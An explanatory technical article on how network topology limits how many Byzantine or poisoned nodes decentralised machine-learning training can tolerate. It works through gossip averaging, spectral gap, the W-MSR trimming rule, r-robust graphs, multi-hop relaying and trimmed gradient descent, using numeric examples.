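# How network topology limits the number of poisoned nodes that decentralised training can tolerate

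## Training without a server, and what a poisoned node can do

Decentralised training fits one machine-learning model on many machines, with none of them in charge. Each machine keeps its own data and a full copy of the model. It trains its copy for a step, exchanges copies with a few other machines, averages the copies it receives with its own, and repeats. After enough rounds the copies are nearly identical and reflect every machine's data, although the machines never share the data itself. Federated learning, which is better known, also alternates local training with averaging, but a central server usually does all the averaging.

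One reason to train without a server is to avoid concentrating traffic on one machine. With n machines, a server exchanges n models every round, while a machine in a decentralised network exchanges one with each neighbour, or two on a ring. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran both arrangements on up to 112 graphics processors and found decentralised training up to ten times faster where bandwidth was low or latency high. They also showed theoretically that, given enough rounds, decentralised training needs about as much computation as centralised training to reach the same accuracy.

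Without a server, no single machine can compare all the models and discard the outliers. Each machine receives only its neighbours' models, and with plain averaging, each neighbour can directly change the machine's own model.

### One round, step by step

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write xᵢ for the list that machine i, or node i, holds. In decentralised stochastic gradient descent (SGD), node i draws a small random batch of its own data and computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest. It then fetches the current parameters of its neighbours and forms a weighted average of those and its own. Finally it moves that average a small distance against the gradient:

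xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − η gᵢ(t)

Here t is the round number, η is the learning rate (the step size) and wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's parameters, which is zero if they aren't linked. Lian and colleagues point out that the averaging and the gradient step can be swapped without hurting the analysis. For instance, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) train first and average afterwards in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*.

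The weights form the mixing matrix W, which has one row and one column per node. Designers normally make W doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and every column sums to 1. The rows sum to 1 so that each node computes a true average. The columns sum to 1 so that every node's parameters carry the same total weight across the network, and averaging therefore leaves the network-wide mean unchanged. Gabrielli and Tolomei use a common recipe that needs only local information. Two linked nodes give each other the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their degrees (a node's degree is its number of neighbours), and each node gives itself the remaining weight. A central server corresponds to the special case in which every entry of W is 1/n, so that one round gives every node the exact mean.

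Suppose three nodes form a line, A–B–C. B has degree 2, so both links carry weight 1/3. A and C each give their own value weight 2/3, and B gives its own value weight 1/3. If we ignore gradients and the nodes start with the numbers 0, 3 and 9, they hold 1, 4 and 7 after one round and 2, 4 and 6 after two. The values approach the mean, 4, and the gap between the two ends shrinks by a third each round. This repeated averaging is called gossip.

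### How well a graph mixes

The speed of gossip depends on the shape of the communication graph. The crudest measure of that shape is connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal cuts the graph in pieces. For the line it is 1, since removing B separates A from C. But connectivity is a whole number and a blunt one, and most of the machine-learning work on this subject relies on a finer quantity from the graph's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian has each node's degree on its diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes share a link. For the line A–B–C:

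| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the nodes' values gives, for each node, the sum of its differences from its neighbours. A round of gossip subtracts some fraction of that sum, which was one third in the example above.

The multiplication only rescales certain patterns of values. These patterns are the eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are the eigenvalues. Full agreement (1, 1, 1) gives zero, because there are no differences. The pattern (1, 0, −1) is unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1, and the pattern (1, −2, 1) is tripled. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the second smallest, written µ2, is 1. Graph theorists call µ2 the algebraic connectivity. Its eigenvector is the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, typically one between two halves of the network with few links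 between them.

Mohar (1991), in *The Laplacian Spectrum of Graphs*, collects the basic facts. µ2 is above zero only if the graph is connected, adding a link never lowers it, and (complete graphs aside) it never exceeds the ordinary connectivity. Some small cases show how it moves:

| Graph | µ2 | Largest eigenvalue | Spectral gap γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nodes in a line | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Four nodes in a line | 0.59 | 3.41 | 0.17 |
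| Four nodes, one of them a hub | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Four nodes in a ring | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Four nodes, all linked | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last column is µ2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses this ratio because the largest eigenvalue limits the safe size of a gossip step. With the step at that limit, the slowest disagreement shrinks by a fraction γ per round, which is one third in the example. Other papers, including *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), compute a spectral gap from the eigenvalues of W instead. The numbers differ somewhat, but both versions equal 1 on a complete graph, where a single step brings every node to the mean.

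Large sparse graphs mix much more slowly. According to *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020), the mixing rate for n nodes is proportional to 1/n on a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up) and to 1/n² on a ring. A ring of 100 nodes therefore mixes about a hundred times more slowly than a ring of 10.

### One node that does not move

Now suppose a fourth node, S, joins the end of the line, next to C. S ignores the protocol and sends the number 100 every round. The honest nodes keep averaging as before, with weight 1/3 on each link.

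| Round | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 37.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 14.1 | 47.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 52.0 | 73.3 | 100 |
| 50 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |

Without S, the three nodes would have settled at 4. With it, they still agree, but on a number set by S, and A reaches that number without ever exchanging a message with S. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* cites earlier proofs that one such node can bring a whole network to any value under linear averaging. Adding links does not prevent this, because it speeds up the attack as well as honest averaging. If all four nodes are linked to one another, each weight is 1/4, and the honest nodes jump to 28 after one round and reach 94.6 after ten.

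In actual training, the honest nodes' gradients would pull back, and a stubborn node would leave the network at some compromise between its parameters and good ones. An attacker can do more by choosing what to send each round. Suppose the operator of S wants C to hold 1,000 after the first round and can read the current values of B and C, which are 3 and 9. The operator sends 2,988, because (3 + 9 + 2,988)/3 = 1,000. Gaucher and colleagues make the same point for full models, where a single Byzantine neighbour can move a plain averaging update to any value, and gossip then spreads the damage. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, note that the attacker can force honest parameters to zero or make them grow without limit.

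A message of 2,988 among single digits is easy to spot, and defences work by discarding or shrinking such outliers. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) observe in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* that a node can instead falsify its own starting value and then follow the protocol exactly. No defence can rule out this subtler attack. If C claims to start at 15 instead of 9, the line settles at 6 instead of 4, and nobody can prove the claim false because only C knew its true value. A defence may therefore be able to limit an attacker's influence, but it cannot remove it.

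### Byzantine and malicious, total and local

Results about tolerance depend heavily on what the bad nodes may do and on how one counts them. The literature has two main models of behaviour:

- A *Byzantine* node may send anything at all, including different messages to different neighbours in the same round.
- A *malicious* node may also choose its values freely, but it has to send the same one to all its neighbours.

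A malicious node is thus a special case of a Byzantine node. In both models, the bad nodes normally have full knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and can collude.

A triangle shows how much a poisoned node gains from being able to send different numbers to different neighbours. Suppose honest nodes A and B hold 0 and 9, the third node S is poisoned, and every weight is 1/3. If S must send both the same number, A and B compute the same average and agree after one round, whatever the number is. If S can send them different numbers, it can send −9 to A and 18 to B. A then computes (0 + 9 − 9)/3 = 0 and B computes (0 + 9 + 18)/3 = 9, so neither value changes. S can repeat this every round and keep A and B from ever agreeing.

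Which model applies depends on the hardware. LeBlanc and colleagues tie the malicious model to networks where all neighbours necessarily receive the same signal, such as radio broadcast or robots that watch one another through sensors. In decentralised training, a node sends its parameters to each neighbour in a separate transfer over a point-to-point link, and nothing in the basic protocol forces these transfers to match. The Byzantine model is therefore the relevant one, and guarantees that hold only against malicious nodes do not automatically apply.

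An *F-total* bound allows at most F misbehaving nodes in the entire network. An *F-local* bound allows at most F among the neighbours of any honest node, so it can allow far more overall. If every third node in a ring of twelve misbehaves, a third of the network is bad, but each honest node has only one bad neighbour, so the set is 1-local. The local count suits averaging, where the harm to a node comes directly through its own links. Gaucher and colleagues generalise it to unequal weights with the Byzantine weight b, which is the largest total averaging weight held by any honest node's Byzantine neighbours. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has.

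### False parameters and poisoned data

People use "poisoning" for two different things. In model poisoning, a node sends parameters that no honest training run would have produced, as S does above. In data poisoning, a node follows the protocol and sends the parameters its training produces, but its training data is bad, for example because somebody has flipped the labels on its images.

Gabrielli and Tolomei model data-poisoned and Byzantine nodes alike, as a clean update plus a perturbation of some size and direction. This works for tracing how an error travels through a graph, but it leaves out what limits the size of the error. A node training on mislabelled images still takes SGD steps, and a reasonably smooth loss limits how large those steps can be. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows formally that the regularity of the loss function constrains data-poisoned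 machines, while nothing constrains Byzantine ones, which therefore do more harm to performance on new data.

Topology decides the outcome under Byzantine attacks, but it may hardly matter under label poisoning. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that the ordinary weighted average is robust to poisoned labels whatever the topology, even though a single stubborn node defeats it.

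### How many, and on which graph

Classical computer science has an exact limit for one version of the problem, reaching agreement. Pirani and colleagues report that honest nodes can always agree if and only if the Byzantine nodes number fewer than half the graph's connectivity and fewer than a third of all nodes. A ring has connectivity 2, so it tolerates none. Four fully linked nodes tolerate one. However, the algorithms that achieve this require every honest node to have a complete map of the network and do a great deal of computation. A machine in a training run typically has little beyond its neighbours' parameters, and it has to process millions of numbers per round with a local filter that needs little computation.

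Under those conditions, counting the bad nodes is not enough, because their position affects which honest nodes stay connected. The relevant graph is the honest subgraph, which is the communication graph with all Byzantine nodes and their links removed. For example, an attacker might corrupt one node in a line of four. If it is an end node, the honest subgraph is a line of three with µ2 = 1. If it is one of the middle two, the honest subgraph splits into two pieces, µ2 is 0, and every message between the pieces passes through the attacker.

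Control theorists and machine-learning researchers have each proposed a graph property as what determines how many Byzantine nodes local filters can tolerate. In control theory it is r-robustness, which requires that, of any two separate groups of nodes, at least one contains a node with at least r neighbours outside its group. In machine learning, for rules that clip or discard suspicious differences, it is µ2 of the honest subgraph compared with the Byzantine weight b. In 2025 Gaucher and colleagues still described the number of Byzantine nodes that an arbitrary network can tolerate as an open question, and they suggested working out the link between the two properties.

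## The W-MSR rule and r-robust graphs

Control theorists studied the averaging half of decentralised training without the gradients. Each node starts with a single number, and the honest nodes have to agree although some of their neighbours send false values. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, introduced the filtering rule that most of this work uses, Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), and the associated graph property, r-robustness. Two years later LeBlanc and colleagues, including Zhang and Sundaram, published the theorems that people now cite.

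### One update, line by line

Whoever runs the network first picks a number F, the largest number of misbehaving neighbours that any honest node should expect. In every round, each honest node then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values strictly larger than its own. If there are F or more, it discards the F largest. If there are fewer than F, it discards all of them.
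3. It does the same with the values strictly smaller than its own, discarding the F smallest.
4. It averages whatever is left with its own value, which it never discards.

Finally, node i takes the usual weighted average, xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) xⱼ(t), but only over itself and the neighbours it kept. The weights must add up to 1, and each must be at least some fixed positive number α. The simplest choice is equal weights.

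Suppose F = 2, and a node holding 5 receives 2, 6, 10, 12 and 100. Four values are above its own, so it discards the two largest, 12 and 100. Only one value is below its own, fewer than F, so it discards that too. It averages 5, 6 and 10 and moves to 7. Averaging all six values would have moved it to 22.5.

The older Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) rules come from computer scientists who mostly considered networks in which all machines are linked. An MSR node lists its own value with those it receives and always discards the F largest and F smallest. In the example, it would discard 2, 5, 12 and 100, average 6 and 10, and move to 8. The discarded 5 is its own value, the only one it knows to be honest. MSR rules may also use only some of the surviving values and always weight them equally, whereas W-MSR uses them all and permits unequal weights. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in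 Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) analyses an intermediate version, in which nodes always discard the F largest and F smallest received values but keep their own. In the example, this gives (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5.

Trimming protects a node even though it can't tell which of its neighbours are bad. Suppose a false value survives and is larger than the node's own. The node must then have discarded F other values at least as large. At most F neighbours misbehave and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values was honest. The false value therefore lies between two honest values, the node's own and a larger one. The same argument works from below, so after every round all honest values are still within the range that the honest values spanned before it. This safety property holds on any graph.

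A W-MSR node trims by rank, discarding the most extreme values however close they are to its own. This is important because a simpler filter, which ignores every neighbour whose value differs from the node's own by more than a fixed amount, may be exploitable. Zhang and Sundaram argue that an attacker could wait until the honest values have drawn close together, then keep its own value just inside the limit and slowly drag the honest nodes to any value it chooses.

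The honest nodes need to agree as well as stay safe. In the line from the previous section, A, B and C hold 0, 3 and 9, and a stubborn node S next to C sends 100. With F = 1, C discards both 3 and 100 and stays at 9. B discards 0 and 9 and stays at 3, and A discards 3 and stays at 0. The rule removes S's influence, but it also stops the honest nodes from influencing one another, so they never agree.

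### Why connectivity is the wrong measure

Removing a single node can cut the line, but much better connected graphs fail in the same way. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four, X and Y. Each node links to every other node in its group and to exactly two in the opposite group, so it has five neighbours. The graph has connectivity 5, so by the classical limit for nodes that know the whole network, it should tolerate two Byzantine nodes.

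Suppose W-MSR runs with F = 2, every node in X starts at 0, and every node in Y starts at 10. Each node in X receives exactly two values above its own, both 10, and discards them, which leaves only 0s. Each node in Y likewise discards its two 0s. No value changes in the first round, so none ever changes. The filter alone makes the two groups disagree forever, although no node has misbehaved.

For n nodes, Zhang and Sundaram build a graph of connectivity ⌊n/2⌋ + F − 1 that gets stuck in the same way. With 100 nodes and F = 2, the connectivity is 51. Vaidya and colleagues give a more familiar example, the hypercube, in which each node has a binary address and links to the nodes whose addresses differ in one digit. A hypercube of 1,024 nodes has connectivity 10, which is enough for four Byzantine nodes by the classical limit. But if the nodes are split by any one digit, each has only one neighbour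 in the other half, so both halves can get stuck even with F = 1.

Connectivity counts the separate paths between nodes, including paths through other nodes. Algorithms that relay messages can use those paths, but a W-MSR node only uses values that arrive directly, and it treats a small minority of differing neighbours as suspect. Whether outside values can influence a group therefore depends on how many links from outside arrive at the *same* member. LeBlanc and colleagues make a similar point about expander graphs, in which every group has many outside neighbours, but the links to them may be spread so thinly that no single member has enough.

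### Reachable sets and robust graphs

Zhang and Sundaram turn that idea into a property of a group. A set of nodes is *r-reachable* if at least one of its members has r or more neighbours outside the set. For W-MSR, the relevant value is r = F + 1. Suppose all members of a set hold the same value and every node outside holds a lower one. A member with F outside neighbours discards all of their values. A member with F + 1 keeps at least one, so its own value falls, and it can then start to pull the other members down.

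A graph is *r-robust* if, for every pair of disjoint non-empty sets of nodes, at least one of the two is r-reachable. The definition uses pairs because disagreement needs two stuck groups, one at a high value and one at a low one, so it is enough for one of them to be reachable. The two sets need not cover the graph, because nodes with values in between may belong to neither.

With two-way links, a graph is 1-robust exactly when it is connected. A ring of four nodes is only 1-robust, because if it is split into two pairs of neighbours, each node has just one link to the other pair. Four fully linked nodes are 2-robust. The two-group graph above is 2-robust but not 3-robust, because no node in X or Y has three links across. No graph on n nodes can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and a fully linked graph reaches that maximum. LeBlanc and colleagues show a graph with connectivity 3 that is 3-robust,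 so a less connected graph can be more robust.

Ordinary r-robustness may not ensure agreement when some of the nodes in the two sets are themselves malicious. LeBlanc and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-robust graph and F = 2, in which two sets each contain exactly one node with three outside neighbours. If those two nodes are malicious and hold their starting values, the remaining members have at most two outside neighbours each, and both sets freeze.

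The remedy is to ask for several such nodes. A graph is *(r, s)-robust* if any two disjoint non-empty sets pass at least one of three tests:

- every node in the first set has r or more neighbours outside it;
- every node in the second set has r or more neighbours outside it;
- the two sets together contain at least s nodes with r or more neighbours outside their own set.

With s = F + 1, the third test requires at least F + 1 nodes that each have r or more neighbours outside their own set, so F malicious nodes can't account for all of them. A set of one or two nodes may be too small to meet this requirement, so the first two tests accept a set if all its members have that many outside neighbours. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary r-robustness.

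### The conditions for agreement

The table lists when W-MSR with parameter F brings honest nodes to agreement on a fixed graph, regardless of their starting values or what the bad nodes do.

| Bad nodes | Condition | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|
| F-total, malicious | The graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust | Yes |
| F-local, malicious | (2F+1)-robust is enough; (F+1)-robust is necessary | No; some 2F-robust graphs fail |
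| F-total, Byzantine | The honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust | Yes |
| F-local, Byzantine | The honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust | Yes |

Vaidya and colleagues independently proved the F-total Byzantine result. Their condition is the same, though they did not use the word "robust". LeBlanc and colleagues restated it in terms of the honest subgraph and extended it to the F-local case.

An operator doesn't know in advance which nodes will be Byzantine, so the honest subgraph has to be (F+1)-robust for every possible choice of them. One test on the whole graph can replace checking each choice. If the graph is (2F+1)-robust, every honest subgraph that an F-local attack can leave is (F+1)-robust, because removing the Byzantine nodes takes at most F neighbours from each honest node, and losing F links per node lowers robustness by at most F. The test is stricter than necessary. The two-group graph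 is only 2-robust, but it tolerates one Byzantine node because removing any one of its eight nodes leaves the other seven 2-robust. It cannot tolerate two, since two exceed what W-MSR with F = 1 can handle, and with F = 2 it can freeze even without an attack.

The F-local malicious row has a gap. To show that 2F-robust graphs can fail, Zhang and Sundaram attach one extra node at each end of a graph. Each extra node receives values from only 2F others, half of them malicious. For example, with F = 1, suppose an extra node holds 0, its malicious neighbour also reports 0, and its honest neighbour reports 5. The extra node discards the 5 and stays at 0. If the extra node at the other end is stuck at 10 in the same way, the network never agrees. The placement is F-local, though it uses 2F malicious nodes in total.

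Limiting each honest node to F malicious neighbours can allow more than F malicious nodes in the whole network. For example, W-MSR with F = 1 tolerates two malicious nodes on the 3-robust graph with connectivity 3, provided no honest node is a neighbour of both. LeBlanc and colleagues also treat the case where the bound is a fraction f of each node's neighbours, which suits networks where some nodes have far more links than others. W-MSR then tolerates malicious nodes if, of any two disjoint sets of nodes, at least one contains a node with clearly more than a fraction 2f of its neighbours outside that set.

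The two F-total conditions give different results for the triangle from the previous section, where honest nodes A and B hold 0 and 9 and S is bad. The full triangle is (2, 2)-robust, so one malicious node can't stop agreement. If S sends 5 to both, A discards the 9 and moves to 2.5, B discards the 0 and moves to 7, and the gap keeps shrinking. But the honest subgraph contains only A and B, and a two-node graph can't be 2-robust, so a Byzantine S can prevent agreement. If S sends 0 to A and 9 to B, each discards the other's value and neither moves.

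More generally, an honest subgraph has n − F nodes, and its robustness can be at most half that number, rounded up. It can therefore be (F + 1)-robust only if n > 3F, which matches the classical limit. Vaidya and colleagues also prove that every node needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours.

Meeting both conditions is not enough. Vaidya and colleagues give an example with seven nodes in a circle, where each node has one-way links to the next five. Each node receives from five others, which is 2F + 1 for F = 2, and seven is greater than 3F. Two Byzantine nodes can still prevent the others from agreeing. If the missing links were added, the network would be fully connected and would tolerate both Byzantine nodes.

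All these results assume that the nodes update in step, but machines in a real cluster run at different speeds. A node that waits for every neighbour may wait forever for a Byzantine one that stays silent. Vaidya and colleagues report in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs - Part II* (2012) that without a common clock, their condition must require 2F + 1 outside neighbours instead of F + 1. Each node then needs at least 3F + 1 neighbours, and n must exceed 5F.

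### Why the conditions work

A graph that fails the condition is unsafe because two sets of its nodes can get stuck at different values. In the Byzantine case, if the honest subgraph is not (F+1)-robust, it contains two disjoint sets in which no node has more than F honest neighbours outside its own set. Suppose every node in the first set starts at 0, every node in the second starts at 10, and any other honest nodes start in between. The Byzantine nodes send 0 to the first set and 10 to the second. Each node in the first set then receives at most F values above its own and discards them all. Each node in the second set likewise discards all the values below its own, so the two sets stay at 0 and 10.

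The attack is slightly different for malicious nodes, because they can't send different values to the two sets. If the graph is not (F+1, F+1)-robust, there are two sets in which at most F nodes in total have F + 1 or more outside neighbours. The attacker takes those nodes and keeps their values constant. Each set still contains at least one honest node, and none of the remaining honest nodes has enough outside neighbours to change its value.

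Vaidya and colleagues prove the stronger result that no other filter would help. Suppose the Byzantine nodes send −5 to the first set instead of 0. A node there, holding 0, sees at most F values above 0 and at most F below it, so either group could be false. If the high values are false, the honest values all lie between −5 and 0, and a safe rule must not move above 0. If the low values are false, it must not move below 0. The node can't tell which group is false, so it has to stay at 0. This applies to any rule that computes a node's next value from the current ones alone and never leaves the honest range. To do better on the same graph, the nodes would have to remember past messages, relay them, or give up that strict form of safety.

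The other direction, that a robust enough graph guarantees agreement, uses the safety property. The largest honest value never rises and the smallest never falls, so each approaches a limit. If the limits were different, say 10 and 0, the largest honest value would eventually be extremely close to 10 and the smallest extremely close to 0. The proof then puts all nodes with values near 10 in a top set and all those with values near 0 in a bottom set.

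The graph condition guarantees that one of these sets, say the top one, contains an honest node with F + 1 suitable neighbours outside the set, all with clearly lower values. The node discards at most F of them, so at least one lower value enters its average with weight at least α, and the node's value drops by a definite amount. If we then tighten the definition of "near 10" slightly, the node that dropped is no longer in the top set. No honest node from outside can have entered it, because each gives its own, lower value a weight of at least α.

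Repeating this removes at least one honest node from the top or the bottom set in every round. After at most as many rounds as there are honest nodes, one of the sets has no honest nodes left. If it is the top set, every honest value is now below 10 by some margin, which is impossible because the largest honest value approaches 10 from above and can never be below it. The two limits must therefore be equal.

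### Checking the proof by machine

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) translates the F-total malicious theorem into Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work took six person-months and about 11,000 lines of code. The theorem is correct, but the original write-up was imprecise in several places.

According to the theorem, a graph is robust if and only if the honest nodes agree under *all* permitted attacks and starting values. The equivalence doesn't hold for each attack separately, because a graph that isn't robust can still survive a weak attack. So if a training run on a sparse graph survives one particular attack, that doesn't contradict the theorem.

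Tekriwal and colleagues also found that the original proof of sufficiency used only the third of the three tests for (r, s)-robustness, and they supplied the argument for the other two. The proof of necessity gave no complete counterexample with explicit weights, so they built one. The original also defined weights only for honest nodes, but it defined a malicious node as one that departs from the normal update, which requires that node to have weights too.

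The proof by Tekriwal and colleagues covers fixed graphs and exact real numbers. Computers round real numbers, and neural networks often store parameters with 16 bits or fewer. They leave the effect of rounding as an open question.

### What the nodes agree on, and how fast

The theorems guarantee that all honest values approach one common number between the smallest and largest honest starting values, but this number need not be close to the honest mean.

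The filter can move nodes away from their mean even without an attacker. Suppose four fully linked honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0 and 8, with F = 1. The three nodes at 0 each discard the 8 and stay at 0. The fourth discards one zero, averages 8, 0 and 0, and drops to 2.67. Its value keeps falling until the group settles at 0, although the mean of the starting values is 2. Plain gossip would have kept the mean, but trimming doesn't, because one node may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour still uses that node's value. In training, the node with the 8 might be the only one with a rare kind of data.

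LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a (2, 2)-robust network of 14 nodes in which the best-connected node was malicious. Under plain averaging, it drove the other nodes' values outside their initial range and kept them from agreeing. W-MSR prevented both. They note that the malicious node could still have steered the group to any value between 0 and 1, the range of the starting values, by starting at that value and never changing it.

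LeBlanc and colleagues defend this kind of guarantee with two examples. If sensors all measure roughly the same temperature, any value in the honest range is a decent answer. In optimisation, if each node starts from the minimum of its own convex error function, a weighted average of those minima estimates the joint minimum with bounded error. Both arguments are good only when the honest nodes' starting values are close together.

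The guaranteed convergence is very slow. For their version of the rule, Vaidya and colleagues prove that the gap between the largest and smallest honest values shrinks over l rounds by at least the fraction αˡ/2. Here l is the number of rounds that one set's influence may need to spread through the other, and it can be as large as n − F − 1. For a graph that passes the test and has 20 nodes with five neighbours each and F = 1, α is 1/4 and l may be up to 18. With l = 18, the bound guarantees a reduction of less than one part in a hundred billion every 18 rounds, so halving the gap could take over a trillion rounds.

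Convergence should not be that slow in practice, because the bound assumes that influence passes through the network one node at a time and that each newly reached node moves as little as the weights allow. On a fully linked graph, a set's influence reaches every honest node in one round. In the 14-node simulation, the honest nodes converged within a 200-round run. Still, the theorems don't give a useful estimate of how many rounds a trainer should budget for. The spectral gap provides one for plain gossip, but r-robustness has no equivalent.

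### Relaying messages over several hops

If a graph isn't robust enough, one option is to let nodes relay one another's values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR to nodes that use values from up to l hops away. But a bad node can then falsify the values it relays as well as its own. Since one bad node may produce many false values, discarding only the F largest is no longer sufficient.

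The solution uses the path that each message has taken. A *message cover* is a set of nodes that touches every path in a group of messages. If F nodes can cover a group of messages, then F poisoned nodes could have produced or altered all of them. Each honest node therefore discards the values it has received, starting with the largest and working down, for as long as F nodes can cover all the discarded messages. It does the same from the smallest value up, then averages the rest.

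In their worked example, nodes 1 to 5 hold 2, 4, 100, 8 and 10, and F = 1. Node 3 is malicious and reports 100 for everything. Node 1 is linked to nodes 2, 3 and 5, and each of them relays node 4's value. Node 1 therefore receives 4, 100 and 10 directly, and three reports of node 4's value: 8, 100 and 8. Both 100s came through node 3, so one malicious node could account for them. The next largest value is the 10 from node 5, and accounting for that as well would take two malicious nodes, more than F allows. Node 1 therefore discards both 100s but no other high value. It averages 2, 4, 8, 8 and 10 and moves to 6.4. If it had discarded only one value, a false 100 would have gone into the average.

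The graph condition has the same form as before, except that it counts separate paths of at most l hops that start outside the set and don't pass through a bad node on the way, instead of counting outside neighbours. Yuan and Ishii prove that the nodes reach agreement despite F malicious nodes if and only if the graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust in this wider sense. For example, ordinary W-MSR can't tolerate one malicious node on a ring of four, because two neighbouring pairs can get stuck at different values. With two hops, a node also receives the value of the far member of the opposite pair, and the ring meets the condition. The hypercube's weak cut disappears for the same reason.

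Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, treat the Byzantine case, in which the honest subgraph must be robust under a definition that counts paths. Every path into a node passes through one of its neighbours, so however far messages are relayed, a node needs at least 2F neighbours against malicious nodes and 2F + 1 against Byzantine ones. A ring gives each node only two neighbours, so it cannot tolerate a single Byzantine node.

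Nodes in consensus theory exchange single numbers, so relaying adds little traffic. In neural network training, each message is a whole model. A node with d neighbours receives d models per round under the one-hop rule. If every node also relays the models it receives, with one copy for each path, the total at two hops is d + d(d − 1) = d². With six neighbours and a model of a billion parameters at two bytes each, the traffic into every node grows from 6 models (12 gigabytes) to 36 models (72 gigabytes) per round. Three hops can bring it to 186 models, or 372 gigabytes.

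Every node also needs a map of the network up to l hops and must be able to verify which neighbour sent each message. If it filters each parameter separately, it must sort the values and compute message covers a billion times per round. The event-triggered version reduces traffic by having a node transmit only after its value has changed by more than a set threshold, but the nodes then agree only to within some error. In training, every gradient step changes the parameters, so the saving may be smaller than in the consensus simulations.

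Relaying makes most sense where the links are physically fixed, as with radios or robots that can only reach nearby devices. Machines in a data centre or on the internet can usually open a connection to any other machine, so the bandwidth used for relaying would often be better used for direct links. In the five-node example, node 1 received node 4's value three times. A direct link would have delivered it once, and no other node could have altered it on the way.

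## Combining trimming with gradient steps

W-MSR brings honest nodes to agreement, but training must also move them towards a good model. In the simplest setting that combines the two, each node i has a private convex function fᵢ of a single number x, such as the error of a one-parameter model on the node's own data. A convex function never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also the global one. The nodes must find the x that minimises the average of all their functions.

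Without attackers, nodes can solve this by averaging and then taking a gradient step, with a step size αₜ that shrinks towards zero so that they converge. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) shows that shrinking steps make a stubborn node more dangerous. The honest gradients would otherwise force a compromise, but their effect fades with the step size while averaging does not weaken, so every honest node converges to whatever constant the stubborn node sends.

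### Trim, then step

Sundaram and Gharesifard's remedy is to apply the W-MSR filter before the gradient step. Node i computes the slope of fᵢ at its filtered average and subtracts αₜ times that slope from the average. They assume that the slopes are bounded.

They prove that the honest nodes still agree if αₜ tends to zero and the graph is robust enough. Against F-total malicious nodes, the exact condition is (F+1, F+1)-robustness, the same as without gradient steps. Against F-local Byzantine nodes, (2F+1)-robustness of the whole graph is enough.

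The proof for malicious nodes bounds the gap between the largest and smallest honest values. Let h be the number of honest nodes, η the smallest weight a node may use, and δ the most any later gradient step can move a node. Over h rounds, filtering removes at least a fraction ηʰ/2 of the gap, and the gradient steps add at most 2hδ. As the step size αₜ shrinks, so does δ, and the gap closes. If the step size stays constant, the bound allows a permanent gap of up to 4hδ/ηʰ. For ten honest nodes and η = 1/4, that is about 42 million times δ, so the theorem is practically useless for training with a constant step size.

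If the step sizes add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, the honest values end up between the smallest and largest of the honest nodes' minimisers, the points where their functions are lowest. For example, if three honest nodes hold x², (x − 3)² and (x − 9)², their values end up between 0 and 9. While all honest values are above 9, every honest gradient step is downwards, and the filter never lets a node use a value above the largest honest one. The largest honest value therefore keeps falling, and it can't stall above 9 because the steps add up to infinity.

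### Why the true optimum is out of reach

The average of these three functions is lowest at 4. An algorithm that always found this point would be better, but Sundaram and Gharesifard show that it would have no defence against a lying node. Suppose an attacker controls a fourth node and wants everyone to compute 100. The node follows the algorithm but pretends to hold (x − 388)². The average of the four functions is lowest at (0 + 3 + 9 + 388)/4 = 100, so an algorithm that finds exact optima must return 100. As with a false starting value, nobody can prove that the node's function is false.

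In one of the algorithms in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015), nodes keep a record of the gradients that each node reports. A Byzantine node that the others have not isolated can then only act as an honest node with some permissible convex function would, though it can still choose that function.

Algorithms that do keep honest nodes between their own minimisers perform worse as a result, even when nobody attacks. Sundaram and Gharesifard's example works for any number of nodes divisible by four. With 100 nodes, 75 inner nodes all link to one another, and each of the 25 outer nodes links to three inner nodes of its own. The graph is 3-robust, which is enough to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour per honest node.

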